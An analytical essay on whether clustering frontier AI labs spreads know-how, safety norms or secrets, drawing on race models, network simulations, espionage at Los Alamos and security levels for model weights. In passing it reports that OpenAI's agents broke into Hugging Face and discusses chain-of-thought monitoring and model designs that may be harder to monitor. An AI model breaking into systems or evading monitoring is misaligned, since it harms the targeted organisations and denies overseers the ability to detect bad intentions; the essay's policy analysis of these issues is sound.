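If knowledge tends to stay near its source, a single cluster may keep much of it in one region, whereas a company with research offices in ten countries would train possible future competitors in all ten. This is an argument only against dispersal abroad, since moving a lab from San Francisco to Denver would mainly benefit Denver.

The best-known example is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) describes it as perhaps the most important institution in the growth of Chinese AI. Its former staff included Baidu's president, Alibaba's chief technology officer and the founders of several start-ups worth over a billion dollars. Wang (2016) wrote in a Chinese magazine that more than 500 of its former staff were at big Chinese technology companies.

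The lab still influences AI companies through its former staff. Some hold senior positions at DeepSeek, according to The Standard's *Microsoft retreats in China*. Jiang Daxin, who runs the Shanghai developer StepFun, spent more than 16 years at the lab, according to The Wire China.

In 2015 four of the lab's researchers developed ResNet, a technique for training neural networks with many more layers. They published it immediately, and Microsoft's competitors quickly adopted it, so its spread had little to do with the lab's location. All four researchers later left Microsoft, but three stayed in China. Two joined Megvii, a computer-vision company that the US government later restricted over surveillance in Xinjiang, and another co-founded a self-driving company in Beijing. The lead author, Kaiming He, went to Facebook in California.

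The MacroPolo analysis concludes that China's AI industry would have developed significantly later if Microsoft had never opened the lab. The effect of closing the lab in, say, 2012 is less clear. The ResNet researchers might have moved to Microsoft's headquarters near Seattle, but they might also have joined Baidu or a military laboratory that wouldn't have published their work.

Microsoft's more recent experience suggests that many would have stayed. In 2024 it offered 1,000 of its top engineers in China a transfer to the United States or three other Western countries, and only about a third accepted, according to The Standard. Many senior engineers went to Chinese universities and technology companies instead, so closing a foreign office doesn't bring back its staff's know-how.

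The lab also trained people for other countries. Nearly half of the doctoral students it funded at Chinese universities in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas, according to MacroPolo's *The Talent*. China also gains from training that happens elsewhere. *The returnees* (Liu, 2026) reports that a growing number of AI researchers are going back to China. VoxChina's *Returnees and Innovation* cites research from 2011 showing that returnees had started about a quarter of the high-tech companies in Zhongguancun, a technology district in Beijing. A cluster in California can therefore create rivals in Beijing even if no lab opens an office there.

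Studies disagree about whether multinationals' foreign research centres spread knowledge. Li, in *The Role of R&D Offshoring in Knowledge Diffusion*, used patent citations to track the spread of knowledge from companies that opened research centres in China between 1997 and 2011. After the centres opened, Chinese organisations cited the companies' other patents less, relative to similar patents from organisations that did no research in China. Li's interviews suggest that a company with researchers in China can watch local competitors and retaliate against them, which discourages them from building on its inventions. Earlier studies, mostly of rich countries, had found that foreign research centres increased the flow of knowledge.

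*How do Multinationals Impact China's Technology?* (Ma and Zhang, 2025) uses an economic model to estimate that China's stock of ideas would be 30% smaller without multinational production and the knowledge that spilled over from it. This estimate covers much more than research centres. Li's estimate covers only what patents cite, and a company worried about retaliation has a reason to hide what it has learned. Neither measures the effect of training a generation of researchers, which was probably Microsoft Research Asia's main contribution.

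In the chip industry, know-how has crossed borders when rivals recruited the right person. Liang Mong-song, a senior researcher at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC, left in 2009 and later joined Samsung in South Korea. TSMC sued, and Taiwan's courts barred Liang from working for Samsung until the end of 2015. In 2017 Liang became co-chief executive of SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker. In 2025 a court in Seoul convicted a former Samsung manager of leaking memory-chip technology to CXMT, a Chinese manufacturer.

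TSMC's concentration in Taiwan did not keep Liang's know-how there, and neither Samsung nor SMIC needed a TSMC research centre nearby to recruit him. But both already had factories and large engineering teams, and such know-how would have been worth little to a company without them.

The Microsoft case is good evidence that a foreign lab can help an industry get started, especially where there are few other places to learn. An office in Zurich or Tokyo would probably add less today, because both cities already have strong universities. The host country also matters. Mistral, which grew out of American companies' European labs, is a new competitor but not a hostile state's lab. But it publishes model weights, so people in other countries can use them.

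### When two labs make dangerous discoveries separately

Secrecy between labs achieves less if each can make the same kind of discovery on its own. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They reported the findings to the US government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They said the weaknesses were not an immediate threat to the public.

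Preventing leaks between the two companies would not have kept such findings to one of them. To use invented rates, suppose a finding would leak once a year on average and other labs would independently discover it twice a year on average. It would then stay secret for an average of four months. Halving the leak rate would extend that only to 4.8 months. If nobody else could make the discovery, halving the leak rate would extend the average from 12 months to 24.

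Anthropic and OpenAI did not disclose whether they had found the same weakness, or exactly when each made its discovery. It is also unclear whether being neighbours made a difference. Methods that passed between them years earlier might have helped both build models capable of such work. But two labs on different continents, with similar chips and the same published research, might have done equally well.

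A discovery like this is also useful to different people than a training method is, because someone who learns of a mathematical weakness doesn't need to train a model to exploit it. A state's codebreakers could start work immediately, and a skilled criminal group might be able to as well, depending on how much computing power an attack requires. A lack of AI chips may therefore do little to stop recipients from exploiting this kind of leak.

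Even an announcement without details lets other developers know that AI models can find such weaknesses, which may encourage them to look. Anthropic and OpenAI note that American labs are not the only ones doing research. They also cite the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. That view suits companies that want to continue such testing, but both found weaknesses separately, which gives it some support.

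Defenders already have replacement standards that these weaknesses don't affect, but switching to them takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected the switch to take several years, but now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier. Other organisations will need time too, and until they have switched, even a few more months of secrecy could protect them, whether the threat comes from a leak or from another lab's discovery.

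## Whether closeness makes labs more cautious

Some leaks between neighbouring labs might be acceptable if being close together also made the labs more careful. Petropoulos hoped his sanctuaries would have this effect, but nobody has measured it. The evidence comes from mathematical models of races, misconduct in other industries and what AI labs have done together so far.

Caution could spread between labs through staff. Researchers with friends at another lab hear how it tests its models, and they can object or leave if their own employer does less. In that case, pressure for safety should come mostly from people who know colleagues at several labs, and it should reach practices that outsiders can't see. Caution could also spread because companies copy what they see competitors do. The changes should then appear mainly in things outsiders can observe, such as published safety policies and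 release dates, and haste should spread as easily as caution. Friendships between staff depend partly on location, but copying hardly does, since an executive in London can read a Californian company's safety policy the day it comes out.

### What a lab does when it knows a rival's progress

Neighbouring labs also learn how far along each other's projects are. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used a simple model in *Racing to the Precipice* and found that this knowledge usually increases the danger.

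In the model, each team has a capability that is equally likely to be any number between 0 and μ. It chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended rather than causing a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

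Suppose there are two teams, μ is 2 and e is 1. Team A has a capability of 1.5 and team B 1.2.

If both teams know both numbers, B knows it can win by setting its safety 0.3 below A's. As long as A's safety is above 0.3, B can do this and still have some chance of avoiding disaster, which it prefers to losing. A therefore lowers its safety to 0.3. B could now win only by dropping every precaution, which would make a disaster certain, so it gives up. A wins with a 70% chance of disaster. For any level of enmity e, the leader's safety equals its lead divided by e, up to a maximum of 1.

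If each team knows only its own capability, the best safety level for two teams is capability ÷ (1 + e). Team A chooses 0.75 and Team B chooses 0.6. Team A still wins, but the chance of disaster is only 25%.

If neither team knows even its own capability, each has an even chance of winning. Cutting safety by 0.02 would raise a team's chance of winning by 0.01. It would also make a disaster 0.02 more likely in the half of cases where the team would have won anyway, a loss of 0.01 that cancels the gain. Both teams therefore stay completely safe.

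The table applies the formulas to four situations and averages over all possible capabilities.

| Situation | Risk if teams know nothing | Risk if each knows its own progress | Risk if all know everyone's progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, full enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, half the enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 2) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, full enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 60% | 67% | 67% |
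| Two teams, little enmity, skill matters less (e = 0.2, μ = 0.5) | 0% | 72% | 35% |

Knowing a rival's progress is dangerous when the race is close, because the leader learns that being careful could lose it the race, but it can reassure a leader that is far ahead. If B's capability were 0.4, A would be 1.1 ahead and could take every precaution without losing its lead, but without knowing this it would still choose 0.75. In the last row, full information halves the risk. In a later model of technology races, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager also found conditions under which information about rivals makes a race safer.

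Contact between neighbouring labs might reduce enmity, which here means how much a lab's decision-makers mind losing, as well as spread information. In the first row, sharing information raises the risk from 33% to 42%. By the same formulas, enmity would have to fall by about a quarter, from 1 to about 0.76, to bring the risk back to 33%. Friendships among researchers may not reduce enmity much if investors still care who wins.

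The third row is closest to the San Francisco area today. With five competitors, information makes little difference because the race is dangerous anyway. These labs already hear much about each other's training runs, so they would learn less from sharing a new campus than the table suggests. Dispersing them might make each less sure of the others' progress, but it would also weaken friendships. Reducing the number of competitors has a larger effect, and Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would usually help.

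The model treats capability as fixed, so it leaves out leaks of methods. In the example with full information, a leak that cut A's lead from 0.3 to 0.1 would also cut its safety from 0.3 to 0.1. One conversation could therefore do harm in two ways, by helping B catch up and by letting A know that its lead has shrunk. The percentages aren't forecasts, because real labs compete over many products, can learn from small accidents and can sign agreements, while the teams in the model run a single race and can't make a deal.

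### Who is connected to whom

Some labs also have far more influence than others. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) simulates between 100 and 1,024 developers who either always take precautions or never do. Each developer competes only with its contacts in a network, and those who skip precautions work faster.

In one version, careless developers are one and a half times as fast but have a 50% chance of a disaster that wipes out all their earnings. Leaving out small interim earnings, two careful competitors earn an average of 50 points each per round, and two careless ones earn 37.5 each. If a careless developer meets a careful one, it earns 75 and the careful one gets nothing. Both would be better off if both were careful than if both were careless, but each earns more by being careless, whatever the other does.

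The developers then copy each other. In each step, one developer picks a contact at random and adopts its behaviour with probability

1 ÷ (1 + e^(own earnings − contact's earnings))

where e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. If the contact earned two points more, the chance of copying is 88%. If it earned two points less, the chance is 12%. Developers copy success, whether it came from care or carelessness.

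Cimpeanu and colleagues first connected every developer to every other, then placed them on a grid where each had four neighbours. The results were almost the same, and changed little when each developer had eight neighbours. Carelessness became much less common when a few developers, called hubs, had many contacts and most had few. It fell further when a developer's contacts also tended to know each other. Making a small number of hubs permanently careful moved many other developers towards safety. In long races, where steady earnings matter more than the final prize, one careful hub was usually enough to make everyone careful.

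The hubs were influential largely because they competed in more races and so earned more, which led others to copy them. When the simulation divided earnings by the number of contacts, most of the benefit disappeared. Unequal networks also sometimes made careless conduct more common in long races, even where safety was better for everyone.

The frontier labs are a handful of companies that already watch each other, and sharing a campus would make them do so a little more. This resembles the simulation's case where everyone is connected to everyone, which gives no reason to expect more caution. The simulation is more relevant to the hundreds of smaller developers who look to OpenAI or Anthropic for an example. A careful leader might influence them a good deal, but they can follow its example from anywhere.

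### Bad conduct can cluster too

The finance researchers Parsons, Sulaeman and Titman found that rates of financial misconduct among companies were up to three times as high in some large American cities as in others. Differences in enforcement and in the types of company did not explain the gap. Cities with more corporate misconduct also had more wrongdoing by politicians and doctors, which suggests that local norms influence misconduct.

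Companies and people may choose cities whose habits suit them. Dimmock, Gerken and Graham partly avoided this problem by studying mergers between financial advisory firms. Advisers became more likely to commit misconduct when a merger gave them new colleagues with a record of it. This is evidence that people learn bad habits from colleagues in the same company, but staff at rival labs in the same city have much less contact with each other.

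Closeness could therefore strengthen whatever norm is already common. If most labs in a cluster delay releases to finish their safety tests, one that doesn't may find it harder to recruit. If the most successful lab starts skipping tests and nothing bad happens, its neighbours will be among the first to hear about it. San Francisco has a large community of AI safety researchers and an investment culture that rewards speed, so its labs could plausibly pick up either habit.

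### What rival labs have done together

Labs have shared safety work for several years. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023 to develop common safety practices, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. Microsoft and Amazon have their headquarters in the Seattle area, so the forum's members have never all been based near each other.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's released models, with some safeguards switched off. Anthropic found some of OpenAI's models more willing than its own to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Anthropic's models often declined to answer factual questions when they were unsure. The two companies had both been in San Francisco for about four years by then, but they ran the tests through the kind of API that customers use, which would have worked equally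 well if one of them had been in Tokyo.

Personal ties mattered more for a joint paper published in July 2025, *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. Researchers can read what reasoning models write before answering and look for signs of bad intentions. Contributors from several rival labs and outside organisations urged developers to preserve this ability. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni wrote in an open letter from October 2026, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that they had started the project before joining OpenAI. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI Security Institute, and Balesni had helped found Apollo Research, a London organisation that studies misbehaviour in AI models. Their careers fit the idea that people who know colleagues in several places spread caution. But they had worked on both sides of the Atlantic rather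 than in one cluster, and much of the initiative came from outside the labs.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the largest display of staff pressure. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately slowing AI development. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, OpenAI's chief scientist and John Schulman of Thinking Machines Lab. According to Korbak and colleagues, 394 worked at OpenAI, under 6% of its roughly 7,000 staff.

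According to the statement, every company is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the same problem. Many of the signers already knew each other, and several run their companies' research. If trust among them were enough to overcome this pressure, they would have had less need to ask the government for help.

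Cooperation grew quickly that autumn. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI agreed that AI development needed to slow. Kitson's *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. The three companies were also discussing a body to test advanced models before release, according to Rubio-Licht's *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (2026). Those talks began after an essay by Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind from London.

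Politicians were also putting pressure on the labs. In a statement published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a joint framework for pacing development. On 29 September, six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on safety practices, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

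Location can't explain this timing, because most of the labs had been neighbours for years. In the summer of 2026, however, AI abilities improved alarmingly fast, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and governments began to demand action. Having known each other for years may have helped the labs respond once they had a reason to. But most of what they did together could have happened by video call, and London was involved from the start.

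### The OpenAI dismissals

Sharing safety work can conflict with keeping secrets, as a dispute at OpenAI showed. Around the start of October 2026, the company fired the safety researchers Korbak, Wang and Balesni. It said they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but it did not publish the details or link the firings to the researchers' contact with outside evaluators (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

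The researchers give a different account. Korbak, who was OpenAI's technical contact for METR while it investigated the Hugging Face break-in, says OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR. Wang says the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email. According to the letter, OpenAI had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked. When she accidentally opened a sensitive message, the letter says, she reported it within minutes.

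Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable. The letter says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that Balesni removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

Outsiders can't settle which account is right without the evidence OpenAI has withheld. A company can have good reason to dismiss safety researchers who mishandle secrets, but it can also use vague rules to get rid of critics. Either way, the researchers' former colleagues now have reason to be careful about what they tell anyone outside the company. Korbak and colleagues say staff have become afraid to speak, and they ask OpenAI to clarify how employees may work with outside safety organisations.

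Balesni's work shows why the line is hard to draw. OpenAI's leadership has said publicly that it wants to avoid a race towards models that nobody can monitor. But to agree on limits, labs have to discuss which designs would make monitoring harder, and a design one lab is considering may be among its most valuable algorithmic secrets. The three researchers also deny leaking information to The Information, a technology news site, for an article about a new design that might be harder to monitor. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They don't explain how, but a lab that hears a rival has such a design may feel it has to build one too.

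Location plays no part in either account of the dismissals. More casual contact between labs would give staff more chances to discuss safety, but also more chances to say something that might make an employer suspect a leak. A lab that responded by restricting all outside conversations could end up sharing less safety work than one whose rivals are far away. Clear rules about what staff may discuss, and with whom, would help whether labs are close together or far apart.

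### Which safety knowledge rivals can share

Rivals much more hostile than OpenAI and Anthropic have shared safety technology. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) notes that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries benefited from avoiding an accident, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked.

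The study covers four dangers of sharing safety research: it could advance AI in general, help the rival more than the country sharing it, expose other secrets, or give someone a chance to sabotage the project. It then applies these to different kinds of work. The study is about countries, mainly the United States and China, but the first two dangers are also the ones that would worry competing companies.

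| Safety knowledge | How risky it is to share | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Common procedures, such as how to report accidents | Low | They mostly write down what everyone already knows |
| Ways to check claims, such as how much compute a training run used | Low to moderate | They confirm stated facts, but inspectors may also see hardware and security measures |
| Software for running tests | Usually low | General research tools can also help build better models |
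| Methods of testing for dangerous abilities | Moderate to high | The tests may include tricks that make a model perform better |
| Training methods that make models safer | Depends on the method | Some also make models more capable |

The ratings summarise the arguments of Bucknall and colleagues, except for the last row, which is based on an example they mention in passing. Training on human feedback makes models better behaved and more useful to customers, so a lab that taught the technique to a rival would help the rival's business as well as its safety.

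Tests for dangerous abilities create a similar problem. To find out what a model could do if misused, testers try to get the best performance out of it. One early technique was telling the model to "think step by step", which greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and developers later built the idea into their products. A good test also gives anyone trying to build a dangerous model a way to measure progress. Labs can reduce the risk by sharing results and general procedures while keeping the most effective techniques private.

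These distinctions weaken the case for putting labs close together. The knowledge that is safest to share, such as procedures and definitions, is easy to write down and send anywhere. Closeness helps most with tacit knowledge, which in safety work includes how to get the most out of a model and how to make a training method succeed. This knowledge is also among the most useful for building more capable models, so closeness would do most to spread the safety knowledge that labs have the strongest reason to keep secret.

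Outside auditors could spread some caution between labs without bringing rivals together. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, have agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026 and set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. An auditor that works for several labs can tell one that its tests are weaker than usual without revealing whose are better. It would resemble a hub in the simulated networks, with contacts at many labs and a commitment to safety, but it would lack the earnings that make others follow a hub. It would also hold several labs' secrets, so the labs would have to trust its security as well as its judgement.

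## Whether neighbouring labs can keep their secrets and model weights

Neighbouring labs don't have to share everything. At a guarded site, staff from several labs could discuss whatever their employers had agreed to pool, such as safety findings or warnings about a cyberattack. Guards, vetting and isolated computers would limit what left the site.

The strongest argument for a guarded campus is that labs could split the cost of security. The buildings, background checks and hardware inspections that might stop a hostile state take years to arrange and may need government help. If all the leading labs accepted the same rules at once, none would fall behind the others by being careful. rebuilding.tech proposes that the US government provide similar security support for data centres. The government would set up fast background screening for sensitive jobs, help inspect incoming equipment and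 run a team to test the defences. The campus would extend these measures to researchers.

Researchers from rival labs now mix in an open city with few controls, so a guarded site could reduce leaks even though it would bring them closer together. How much it would help depends on whether a lab wants to protect its model weights or its methods.

### Protecting a file and protecting an idea

Model weights are files, and a lab can keep them on a limited set of machines. It can encrypt them, restrict who may open or copy them, and cap how much data leaves the data centre. Most researchers can work on a model without being able to copy it. But the speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that weights still sometimes sat on researchers' own laptops, and expected labs to confine them increasingly to data centres.

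Clustering labs would make it easier for a spy to meet and recruit people with access to model weights, though each recruit would be less useful if two people had to approve every access. Physical access to the weights depends mostly on where the data centre is, so moving the labs' offices would change it little.

A neighbouring lab is also unlikely to steal weights, since it has a comparable model of its own and a lot to lose in court. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) suggests that developers bound by a credible safety regime wouldn't need to treat each other as threats to their weights, but no such regime exists yet.

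Methods are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, is the most detailed study of the problem. It points out that a method can exist in code, documents, messages and people's memories at once. It found no strong link between how valuable a method is and how easy it is to protect. The transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, is simple enough to explain in casual conversation, so a lab can't assume that its most important secrets are its most complicated ones.

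A lab can still decide which methods are worth protecting. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues suggest asking how many people need to know a method, whether outsiders could infer it from the product, and how long it will stay valuable. A method that rivals will discover on their own in a few weeks may not justify any restrictions.

### Five levels of security

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five levels of security for model weights, each matched to a more capable kind of attacker than the last. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues adapted the levels to the security of methods. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

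| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Typical rules for protecting methods |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Ordinary computer security; any employee can read most research |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Teams share sensitive work only with colleagues who need it |
| 3 | Organised criminals, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Formal groups with access lists, and monitoring of what passes between them |
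| 4 | Most operations by leading state hacking groups | Separate encryption for each group, shielded rooms, limits on travel and remote work |
| 5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated buildings, government-style vetting, possibly living on site |

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues illustrate the levels with a researcher who chooses training data and wants to know how a secret training recipe depends on that data. At level 1 she reads the whole recipe. At level 2 the team that owns it gives her a summary. At level 3 an authorised colleague writes a summary that leaves out the techniques and sends it through a logged channel. At level 5 she doesn't know who works on the recipe. Administrators pass on her question, two researchers write the answer, a security officer checks it, and someone carries it to her building.

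Even level 2 would help in San Francisco, because a researcher who has seen only a summary can't reveal the details at a party. Suppose a lab has 1,000 researchers who all know its ten most important methods. If two of them tell outsiders everything they know, all ten methods leak. If the lab instead divides the researchers at random into ten equal groups that each know one method, the two will leak about 1.9 methods on average. However, this division makes it harder for anyone to see how the ten methods might work together.

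At the upper levels, a lab treats its own teams almost like rival companies. This makes it harder for a guarded site to build trust between labs. Petropoulos hoped trust would grow out of everyday contact, but levels 4 and 5 leave very little unplanned contact about work. Staff could still eat together and become friends, and formal meetings could cover agreed subjects.

RAND's levels reflect expert judgment, and nobody has measured how much they reduce leaks. The workshop behind the 2026 study had twenty experts, most of them security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They largely agreed about levels 1 and 2. Most experts from the intelligence world thought shielded rooms and soundproofing were essential against hostile states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted they were worth the money.

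### What the labs have adopted

Labs have begun to limit what their own employees know about each other's work. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that while OpenAI was developing its first reasoning model, staff could discuss it in shared offices only with colleagues admitted to the project. The rule may partly explain why the technique took so long to reach rivals.

Anthropic publishes more of its plans. According to its log of changes to its safety policy (Anthropic, 2026), in October 2024 the company planned to introduce several clearance levels for staff, with separate permissions for training techniques and settings, require more than one person's approval for access to weights, and sweep its offices for listening devices. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026), Anthropic reports that it has cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems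 that hold weights or customer data. It also temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy.

OpenAI tightened its controls in August 2026, when it announced that it could no longer rule out that a new model had critical cyberattack abilities. SecurityBrief Asia reported that the measures included isolated test environments and stronger encryption for model weights. OpenAI also paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*. Evidently a leading lab will accept some delay for security, at least after a scare.

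None of this protects against the most capable states. Anthropic designed its current protections to stop criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or the most advanced state attackers, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog rud.is. Anthropic says that no frontier developer can stop those attackers yet. Its protections seem close to level 3 on RAND's scale, but level 3 is also meant to cover insiders, who are the people a cluster makes easiest to meet.

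Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It keeps adding computing capacity from providers whose security varies, and attackers are using better AI. As labs make distillation more difficult, stealing the weights also becomes relatively more attractive.

Anthropic recommends that the whole industry adopt security roughly at level 4 once models can replace the rare experts needed to design new biological weapons, or can automate AI research, but it doesn't promise to do this alone. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company now thinks some commitments make sense only if other companies match them, because it might otherwise fall behind. A shared site with common rules would be one way to solve that problem, but a law that applied to every lab at its current location would be another.

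Level 5 is further away. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a detailed standard for data centres at that level, came out only in May 2026. That month Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research workflows under extreme security rules, largely to find out how much the rules would reduce productivity. It had done much less work on comparable physical security, and it has set itself a deadline of July 2027 for a broad set of improvements, including to the security of its data centres.

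### Los Alamos

The best-known guarded research site is Los Alamos, where the United States designed its first atomic bombs. The army opened it in 1943 in the mountains of New Mexico. AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025) describes how scientists arrived with cover stories and lived in government housing. Officials monitored their communication with the outside world. Staff had to report contact with anyone outside their usual circles and were not supposed to discuss their work, even with their families.

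General Leslie Groves, who ran the wider Manhattan Project, wanted each person to know only what their job required. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, argued that scientists would work faster and with more commitment if they understood the whole task and heard about each other's difficulties. Groves partly gave way, letting the scientific staff talk freely inside the technical area and attend a weekly colloquium, but machinists and most other workers could not.

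In the summer of 1944, scientists at Los Alamos found that their plutonium wouldn't work in the simple bomb they had planned. Within weeks, the laboratory reorganised around a much harder design, implosion, which uses explosives to squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Open discussion probably made that change easier, though nobody can know how a laboratory that restricted discussion more would have coped.

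Soviet intelligence still got the bomb's design. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist whom Britain had cleared and sent to the project, worked on the theory of implosion and passed on a detailed description of the bomb. Theodore Hall, a teenage physicist, separately described implosion, which helped Soviet scientists check Fuchs's information. David Greenglass, an army machinist, supplied rough sketches of some parts.

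Fuchs could reveal more than Greenglass, which supports Groves's view that limiting what people know limits the damage they can do. But Fuchs needed to understand implosion to do his job, so a need-to-know rule would not have kept it from him. The same is true of the best-placed insiders in an AI lab, because people who invent a method necessarily know it.

The isolation of Los Alamos did slow Fuchs down. He had been meeting a Soviet courier in New York before his transfer there in August 1944, and they didn't meet again until he visited his sister in Massachusetts the following February. The six-month gap made little difference to a Soviet programme that didn't test a bomb until 1949, but the same delay would matter much more in AI, where methods improve quickly.

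Historians often estimate that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to two years in building its first atomic bomb. It might have saved more if the country had not been short of uranium. A shortage of chips similarly limits what a lab can do with a stolen training method.

Judging by Los Alamos, a guarded site prevents careless talk better than it prevents deliberate spying. Los Alamos also had advantages that AI labs lack: a single employer, a war that made people willing to accept hardship, and no product on sale for outsiders to study.

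### Many secrets in one place

Hall and Fuchs could corroborate each other partly because so much of the bomb's design was in one laboratory. Bringing several AI labs to one site could create a similar problem. In the earlier invented example, four labs each have a 20% chance a year of losing their secrets to a spy. Suppose a shared site cuts that chance to 10%, but a spy who succeeds there gets the secrets of all four.

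| | Four separate labs | One shared site |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of labs that lose their secrets | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Chance that at least one does | 59% | 10% |
| Chance that all four do | 0.16% | 10% |

A shared site is much better if all the labs hold the same dangerous method, because stealing it from any one of them is then enough to do the harm. It is worse if the main fear is that a hostile state will collect everything at once. Strong divisions between the labs would reduce that danger, but also the sharing that was a reason for building the site.

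American AI companies' partnerships with the government's national laboratories are a smaller-scale example of clustering. Los Alamos, for instance, now runs OpenAI's reasoning models on one of its supercomputers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that these partnerships may deter some thieves, since the United States could treat a break-in as an attack on its nuclear programme. But one intrusion could yield both commercial AI secrets and information related to nuclear weapons, and each new partner is another organisation that may have weak security. CSIS also worries that a thief who wanted only commercial secrets could set off a much larger confrontation.

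### How other industries keep secrets near rivals

Quantitative trading firms, many of which work close to competitors in Manhattan, commonly pay departing researchers to stay out of the industry for months, sometimes for a year or more. Many firms also separate their trading teams, so a researcher may never see another team's models.

Renaissance Technologies, one of the most successful firms, did almost the opposite internally. Its founder, James Simons, encouraged researchers to share their work with each other and tied their pay to the whole firm's results. But he kept them on Long Island, well away from Manhattan, and bound them to secrecy. This is about as close as business has come to Oppenheimer's arrangement. It didn't work perfectly, since two researchers left for the hedge fund Millennium in 2003 and Renaissance sued.

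Separate teams don't stop departing employees from taking secrets with them either. In 2024 Jane Street sued Millennium, alleging that two traders who left for Millennium had taken a very profitable options strategy with them. Millennium denied wrongdoing, and the firms settled that December.

AI labs can copy the trading firms' separate teams and pay. But the firms' best protection is probably making departing researchers wait before joining a competitor, and labs in California can't force them to do that.

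In *Local R&D Strategies and Multilocation Firms*, Alcácer and Zhao (2012) studied research clusters in the global semiconductor industry. They found that leading companies responded to a direct competitor nearby by strengthening the links between their own sites. The companies didn't do this when the neighbour worked on similar technology but didn't compete with them for customers.

These links can protect a company by making the work at each site depend on work at its other sites. If a company develops one part of a chip in San Jose and a closely connected part in Austin, a neighbour who learns about the San Jose part still lacks the other. Alcácer and Zhao found that companies with stronger internal links lost less knowledge to nearby competitors and that more knowledge moved between their own sites. The finding is a correlation, and well-run companies may simply be good at both linking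 their sites and protecting their knowledge.

If this carries over to AI, a lab could stay in San Francisco and make its work there less useful to a neighbour by spreading connected projects across its offices in London, New York or Zurich. Each office would need good security, though, and spreading the projects would not protect a method that can be explained in a sentence and understood without the rest of the work.

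### Whether researchers would accept the rules

A guarded site is no use if the best researchers refuse to work there. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, told AI Frontiers that top engineers who had to live in rural North Dakota would join a start-up instead. AI researchers today can choose from several rich employers, some of them abroad, whereas physicists who wanted to work on the bomb in the 1940s had few other places to go.

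Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study, replied that level 5 wouldn't require a whole company to work in a sealed building. Most people at a lab don't need read access to the full weights of its best model, so the strictest rules would apply only to small groups.

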